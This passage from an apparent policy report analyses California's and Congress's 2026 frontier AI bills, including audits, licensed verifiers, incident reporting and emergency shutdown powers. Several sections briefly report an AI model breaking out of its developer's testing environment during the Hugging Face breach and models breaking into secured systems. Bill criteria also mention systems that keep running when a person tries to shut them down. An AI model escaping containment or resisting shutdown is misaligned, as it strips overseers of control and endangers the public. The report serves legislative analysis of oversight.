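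Payment is a problem even with good standards. SB 813 lets a company pay the IVO that assesses it, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents buying a particular verdict, but the company can still hire a friendlier IVO the next year. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, telling a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

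METR's investigation shows that fees are only part of this dependence. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). It spent them on a model from the same family as the one that had taken part in the attack. Needing OpenAI's tools to read the evidence put METR in an awkward position, even if it was entirely honest.

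Proponents have a fairly good answer to the concern that auditors will go easy on the companies that hire them. A panel that Newsom appointed in September recommended that the state license auditors, revoke the licenses of those who lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to companies itself. If the state assigned auditors, a company could still pay for its audit but couldn't replace an auditor for being harsh. Auditors would still need the developer's models and computing power, so the law would also have to guarantee access to them.

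There is also a shortage of auditors. Wiblin, who enthusiastically supports mandatory audits, concedes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. He wants skilled people to found or join auditing organizations and the legislature to fund the agencies that would license them. A legal requirement would create paying customers, which should attract some of those people. The shortage is therefore a reason to phase audits in, and Illinois's 2028 start leaves some time. But the people who understand frontier models best can usually earn more by building them, and strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool further.

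The hardest objection is that an audit may not be able to establish whether a model is safe to release. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, protected its model weights as it described and reported its incidents, because these questions about records and conduct don't need a settled science of AI safety. Nat Purser of AVERI told AP that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful, because it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

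An outside audit could have helped modestly in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure the model's autonomy, and an auditor would have had no better one. But an auditor with access before the release could have pointed out the framework's ambiguous wording and asked OpenAI to settle it. Instead, the public had to rely on a watchdog group to raise the matter afterwards.

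Newsom's panel would fill the gap in standards by having the state set minimum ones, drawing on national and international work. According to Wiblin, it would also put the burden of proof on the company, so a court might stop a developer from working further on its models until it showed that it was complying. When nobody can measure a danger reliably, the plan would shift the benefit of the doubt from the developer, who has it under present law, to the public. Developers could fairly reply that they can't prove compliance with a standard that has no agreed test, so the state would need to write standards that an auditor can check.

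### What Sacramento may do in 2027

The panel's four outside experts were Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman. The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November 2026, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them. Together with the accounts by CalMatters and Wiblin, it shows how far they go beyond SB 53:

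| Matter | SB 53 now | November 2026 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own | The state sets a minimum |
| Outside checks | None required | Licensed auditors, through training, development and deployment |
| Loss of control | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Always reportable |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | The state may order one if a company doesn't act |
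| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on safety risks | Contractors and former employees too |
| AI that develops AI | No specific limit | Quarterly reports on computing use, and a state power to cap it |

The rule in the third row would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. In the same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had been investigating OpenAI, sued it over cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reported.

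None of the recommendations is law. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He didn't name the four, but McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development. Newsom also planned an order for the following week that would let agencies prepare for these laws before the legislature passed them. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, is leaving the legislature after winning election to Congress.

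The decision will fall to Xavier Becerra, a Democrat who won the governorship in November and takes office in January 2027. In September, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither he nor his Republican opponent had committed to firm policies on AI safety. By November he was calling the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to move quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

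Wiblin noticed that Becerra's list leaves out the cap on using AI to develop AI. The omission may mean nothing, but the cap would directly restrict the companies' research, so it's an obvious thing to trade away. Anthropic's response was also selective. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed progress on issues "like the independent evaluation of AI models", which the company already supports.

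A California bill that passes in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than that, so they could pass one without Republican votes if nearly all of them agreed. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Newsom would prefer a special session and that AVERI has urged him to call one. Because a new legislature arrives on 7 December, Becerra is more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call it.

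CalMatters reported that laws from a special session could take effect immediately, but Wiblin says they would take effect about three months after the session ends, which matches the state constitution's rule for bills without an urgency clause. A simple majority in a special session in early 2027 could therefore put a binding audit requirement into effect by that summer.

Becerra will also have to find the money. The Los Angeles Times' *Becerra prepares to take helm as governor with few political debts* (2026) quotes a Democratic strategist who expects billion-dollar deficits to limit what he can start. The panel suggested a surcharge on auditors' fees, but the revenue would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, and the state would still need to hire people who can judge the quality of audits.

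## What would the FRONTIER Act do, and can it pass?

The FRONTIER Act would require continuous outside assessment of the largest AI developers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. California's SB 53 does neither. The bill has almost no chance of becoming law before it lapses on 3 January 2027, and its Democratic sponsor is already rewriting it.

### How a 269-page draft became H.R. 9925

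Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 and asked for comments before formally introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call. The draft is 269 pages long, partly because it absorbed several existing bipartisan bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists provisions on fraud, AI education, cybersecurity and data center energy use, and one that would give CAISI, the federal testing office, a statutory basis.

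Saxena reported that the package might have needed attention from eight House committees as a single bill, but the sponsors split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The rules for frontier developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

By then, groups representing industry, civil society and labor had opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A supporter quoted in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

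The sponsors left out the draft's whistleblower protections. The bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the two texts, points out that an employee who did so could still lose their job. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which preferred the bill to the draft overall, made the same complaint in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

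### What each tier must do

The bill's duties increase across three tiers: frontier developers, large frontier developers (over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months) and very large frontier developers (over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period).

**All frontier developers** must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The required contents are close to those in California's law. If a developer releases a model confidentially for security reasons, it can delay the public report, but it must send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run most of the system. The Under Secretary would also receive the full text of anything the developer redacts, whereas California only requires the developer to keep it on file.

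The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. California allows 15 days. Because the federal definition counts any loss of control, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face breach. The bill does less to prevent such a breach, since its list of framework topics doesn't include keeping a model contained during tests. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, wants to add language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

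Fines for breaking these rules run up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Unlike California's fines, they also apply to small frontier developers. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the incident reports and could sue, but a state's case would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violation. The bill is weaker than California's law on false statements because it covers only those a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, not those in a speech or blog post.

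**Large developers** would also have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. In California, the company decides how demanding its framework is. Under the U.S. House text, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements by regulation within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. This could stop companies from writing frameworks too vague to violate, though an Under Secretary who disliked regulation could set the minimum very low.

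Every year a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it followed its framework. The auditor gets access to the necessary records, staff and systems. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and although the developer can pay the auditor, the payment can't depend on the result. The audit report must describe and explain any material departure from the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

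Large developers must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. They must register, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. Those that are privately held must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, a negligible amount for a company spending billions.

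**Very large developers** have all these duties and must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO).

### What an IVO would check

The annual audit checks whether a company followed its own plan, but a company can fully comply with a bad plan. An IVO would assess whether the plan is good enough.

The Under Secretary would license each IVO after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and has adequate methods. The IVO would then judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

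A model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits, with a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, would pass the test because the expected loss is only $5 billion. At a 5 percent chance, the expected loss would be $25 billion and the model would fail. But nobody has a reliable way to tell a 1 percent chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 5 percent chance, and the bill gives no method for weighing deaths against dollars. It leaves such questions to regulations and to the plan that each IVO submits with its application. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people exposed to the danger see little of the benefit.

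The IVO must report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it has done or intends to do about the recommended fixes. The IVO has another seven days to judge whether the response is adequate, and its opinion reaches the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. If new evidence overturns an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must issue a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

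If an IVO determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate and that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

A developer must describe its response to the recommendations, but the section on IVOs does not plainly require it to carry them out. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Those rules could create that duty, but the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may apply only to them.

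Supporters of outside assessment have noticed the problem. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit behind California's SB 813, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification, but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology is more skeptical of audits in general. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The bill looks easy to repair on this point. A sentence requiring developers to make the fixes, with a right to contest them, would solve most of the problem.

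It is harder to say whether the IVOs would be rigorous. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. This gives it a strong reason to report what it finds. However, the developer picks its IVO, and nothing in the text stops the developer from switching later. The bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, firms might refuse to assess the most dangerous models, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, a careless IVO would risk almost nothing except its license. The Government Accountability Office would report every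 year on whether IVOs are independent and whether there are enough of them.

The bill's requirements would take effect slowly. If a president signed it on 1 March 2027, the rules for frameworks and IVOs would be due by 28 August, and large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish frameworks, hire auditors and register. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first IVO with spare capacity is licensed. If that happened on 1 January 2028, their deadline would be 1 January 2029.

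### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The power reaches developers in every tier, and the Secretary doesn't need to wait for an IVO's referral. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Notice.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, tells the developer, and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there is no time for this, the Secretary can skip it but must give the reasons in writing.
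2. **Provisional order.** The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. It also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.
3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
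4. **Final order.** While the provisional order is in force, and after any hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order based on a full written finding. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts.
5. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must treat the case as urgent. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court decides otherwise. The court can overturn it if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or unlawful.

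A developer can shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing promptly, because the order expires seven days after the Secretary's decision if that comes before the 45 days are up. If the developer asks on the first day, the order can last no more than 38 days. The Secretary must lift any order once the developer has met its conditions or the danger has passed.

Developers have some reason to worry. No court can review a provisional order before a final one replaces it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The only hearing in those first weeks is before the Secretary who issued the order or an officer the Secretary picks. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". For a company about to release its main product, 45 days could be very expensive. Still, a court case can easily take longer than a fast-moving emergency, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional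 order on the same facts.

The meaning of "imminent" could cause more trouble. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that creates such a risk today creates a "present" one, even if the disaster is years away. That reading would give the Secretary much of the early power that Fathom wants. A court might reject it because it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. Congress should clarify the definition in the bill, since the Secretary's whole power depends on it.

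The bill would also limit the government by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. On 1 September, Trahan urged the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill and called existing federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", according to *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (Whitford, 2026). The bill would remove only some of that opacity. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, but the Secretary would only have to publish final orders, so the public might never hear of a provisional one.

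### Three developers under the bill

Suppose three independent companies have each trained a frontier model.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $20 million | $800 million | $30 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | $600 million | $4 billion | $40 billion |
| Tier | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
| Transparency and incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
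| Framework, annual audit, registration, internal-use summaries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Licensed IVO | No | No | Yes |
| Can receive an emergency order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Company B earns about $267 million a year, below California's $500 million threshold, so California doesn't require it to have a framework, but the federal bill would. If any of the three reported an incident 30 days late, it would face a fine of up to $30 million.

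Suppose Company C's IVO determines on 1 June that one of the company's models poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must tell the Secretary by 4 June. The Secretary serves a provisional order on 5 June, which expires on 20 July at the latest. Company C asks for a hearing on 15 June, the last possible day, and gets a decision on 15 July. On 18 July the Secretary issues a final order, which Company C can challenge in court. The final order expires on 16 October unless it is renewed.

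The maximum fine for violating an emergency order is $10 million per violation per day. If Company C kept running the model for 30 days despite the order, it could owe $300 million for that violation. That is 1 percent of its revenue over three years, so it might decide that a valuable model was worth the fine. The same fine would be 15 times Company A's revenue. The other sanctions would matter more to a rich company. If the attorney general shows that a company has violated an order or is about to, the court must order it to comply. Anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs others to, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

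### Trahan's November rewrite

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, without the bill's text. She promised the text in her news release, carried by Targeted News Service, but it had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The new version would widen the duty to report incidents, according to a Politico story that Lau and colleagues summarize. Developers would also face disclosure rules and audits when they use AI systems to build new models with few people involved, a process called recursive self-improvement. The new version would leave stricter state laws in force, whereas the July bill would override them. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico said Trahan might go ahead without him.

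The July bill already covers some of this work, because quarterly summaries and IVO assessments include the risks of using models inside the company. The new rules would presumably require developers to disclose automated AI research as such, even where they saw no catastrophic risk in it. Much will depend on how the rules define it. Engineers routinely use AI tools to write code, so a rule that covered all such use would overwhelm the Under Secretary with reports, but developers could easily avoid a rule limited to research with no human involvement by keeping a person nominally in charge. Governor Newsom's panel recommended a cap on automated AI research for California, but Politico's account doesn't mention one.

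### The path through Congress

H.R. 9925 began with six sponsors, three from each party (LegiScan). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill.

The Energy and Commerce Committee moved more slowly than the sponsors hoped. In August, Subramanyam wanted a markup in September. By 17 September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, after which the safety bill and the rest of the package could go to the House floor in December as a single bill. Whether the hearing took place is unconfirmed. Broadband Breakfast's accounts of the bill at the end of November describe its text and Trahan's rewrite but don't mention a hearing.

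That left about a month for the committee to approve the bill and for both chambers to pass it, and its two main sponsors no longer agreed on what it should contain. Stalled bills sometimes survive by being added to one that Congress has to pass, but the AI measures that lawmakers were trying to add to the year-end defense bill concerned chip exports to China, according to Lau and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act will therefore almost certainly lapse on 3 January 2027, along with any of the 11 companion bills still pending.

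The next House will be much more favorable to Trahan's version. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three not yet counted for either party. They also give the Democrats a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Democrats could pass her bill in the House without any Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. If President Trump vetoed the bill and every Democrat voted to override him, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

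Voters' concern about AI might win over some of those Republicans. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, however, and many of these voters may care more about their electricity bills than about a model escaping its developer's control. More than two dozen House members have also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by two Democrats and a Republican. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, enters the House in January and wants federal law to include independently verified safety standards.

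The Democrats' own plans could slow the bill down. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report, citing Semafor. Democrats have also promised investigations of AI companies and the chipmaker Nvidia, which will take up hearing time. The FRONTIER Act will also compete with other bills, some of which would stop advanced AI development altogether.

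Trahan's hardest problem is finding something to offer Republicans. The July bill gave Democrats federal safety rules and gave Republicans and the industry a single national rulebook. Her rewrite keeps the safety rules but drops much of the national rulebook, although the White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The change makes sense for getting a bill through a Democratic House, but it removes the main reason for a Republican president to sign it. She might have to restore part of the national rulebook in the Senate, where the bill needs Republican votes.

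The duties themselves look less divisive. According to Saxena, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. A narrower law based on those measures could pass in 2027 if the parties agreed on what to do about state laws. Obernolte's decision on the rewrite will be an early sign of whether they can agree.

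## What do the White House, the companies and rival bills propose instead?

The FRONTIER Act leaves emergency stops to the Commerce Secretary. Several other bills would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to convince a judge before it could stop a model, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban the most capable systems. The White House prefers voluntary agreements, although it has already used export controls to stop two models.

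### What the White House does without a law

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up voluntary reviews of frontier models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer can therefore decline the review, and a bad result doesn't legally require it to withhold the model. CAISI's tests also depend on companies' cooperation.

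In practice the government has been less hands-off. Ten days after the order, export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, so officials can use them without finding that a model could cause a catastrophe.

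*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for regulation, so it has an interest in presenting the current system as arbitrary. But the June suspension is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary system.

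On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies' main promise is to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems, AP reported. A company would not break any law by abandoning its promises. The accord allows for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

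In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. No statute backs this deadline, so the government has to rely on persuasion and whatever other leverage it has over the companies, which can be considerable. For example, the administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

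The White House has asked Congress mainly for limits on regulation. Its legislative framework of March 2026 called for a national standard that would override burdensome state AI laws, and opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and two newer bills would each put a new AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, so they conflict with the framework on both points. Trump has also dismissed the fears behind these bills, in September calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

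### The rival proposals in Congress

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who could stop a model | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | Announced for introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Government, after a National Security Agency review | Referred to two House committees |
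| Cantwell framework | Cantwell (D) | Independent auditor, by not confirming compliance | Framework, not a bill |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department, if the developer refuses testing | Introduced; sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn (R) | Federal evaluation program | Bill text without a number |
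| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Homeland Security Department | In a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Congress, through a ban in the law itself | Introduced in both houses |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which his office announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), proposes the most direct form of control. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the assessments. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime that in effect formalizes what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

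Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, internally or externally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The sponsors also promised civil penalties and emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

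The bill could also slow development itself. CAISI could require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They consider this the strongest of the new bills, but its main weakness is delay. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after signing, or around 1 September 2028 if a president signed the bill on 1 March 2027.

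(Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act. Crowell & Moring describe his version as a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST.)

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency. Under their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, developers would hand over a model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it if the government missed its deadline.

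Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reported. Senator Maria Cantwell would rely more heavily on private testers. Her framework would bar developers from releasing a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met federal standards written by NIST. It would also make developers liable for foreseeable harms, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and would normally become its chair in January, so her framework matters more than its early stage suggests.

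The oldest of these proposals is Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed an advanced system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't clearly let the department block a release because of bad test results. In September the senators pressed for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

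Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act has a similar program in one of its 17 titles. Its table of contents (Blackburn, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate*) lists an "obligation to participate" and an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program". Other titles cover children's safety online, copyright, data center costs and political bias in AI. The bill would also repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Any one of these provisions could keep the bill from passing, so the evaluation program would probably have a better chance as part of another bill.

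Another Senate draft bill had more powerful backers. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, worked on it with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that on 10 September the senators were considering introducing it as early as the following week, but it was still a draft in October. Republicans lose their Senate majority in January, but a bill that Thune helped write could still attract the Republican votes that an AI bill needs.

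### Off-switches and bans

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. After a serious incident, the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown. It would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

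The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model. An off-switch also works only on copies the company controls, so it would not stop anyone from running stolen weights.

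The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. The bill would restrict models based on their capabilities, without requiring proof that a particular model was about to cause a disaster.

That makes the definition crucial. A summary of the proposal, quoted by WLRN, covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or could dominate humans. Crowell & Moring list more concrete criteria, including whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's models broke into secured systems in July. If one ability were enough, the ban would cover models that already exist. If a system had to meet every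 criterion, companies could argue for years about whether theirs did.

Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the ban, also plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Company employees who deployed unauthorized systems would face criminal penalties. A milder proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

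Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to license AI companies as well as their models. Her National AI Charter Act, still only a framework, would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. It's unclear who would need a charter because the framework doesn't define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes. Requiring an act of Congress for each large company would also invite lobbying over which competitors got charters.

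Modest measures have better prospects. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections, incident reporting and off-switches could win enough votes to override a veto. Limits on chip exports to China may pass sooner, since both parties' House leaders, according to Lau and colleagues, support adding them to the year-end defense bill.

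### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among members of Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend one.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that could help someone make nerve gas would apparently qualify under Anthropic's draft only if it also posed one of the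 three listed dangers.

The draft would also require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

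Critics object to a regulated company writing the test for stopping its own products. Neely (2026) writes in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that such proposals "tend to set the bar where the proposer can clear it". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Two of Anthropic's models had just been suspended through export controls, so the company would benefit directly from a rule that sent such decisions to a judge.

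Anthropic calls the policies "sensible" and says they follow the framework it published in June. Its spokesperson told AFP that the draft lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". This is true, but it doesn't address the complaint that the threshold is too high. Yeni Şafak also accuses the company of contradicting its June position that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". There is a contradiction only if the draft doesn't count as a strong law. If Bullock is right that it is weaker than a bill already before the House, Anthropic was asking states to give up a lot of authority in exchange for it.

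Anthropic's position has since moved. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation with five parts:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's
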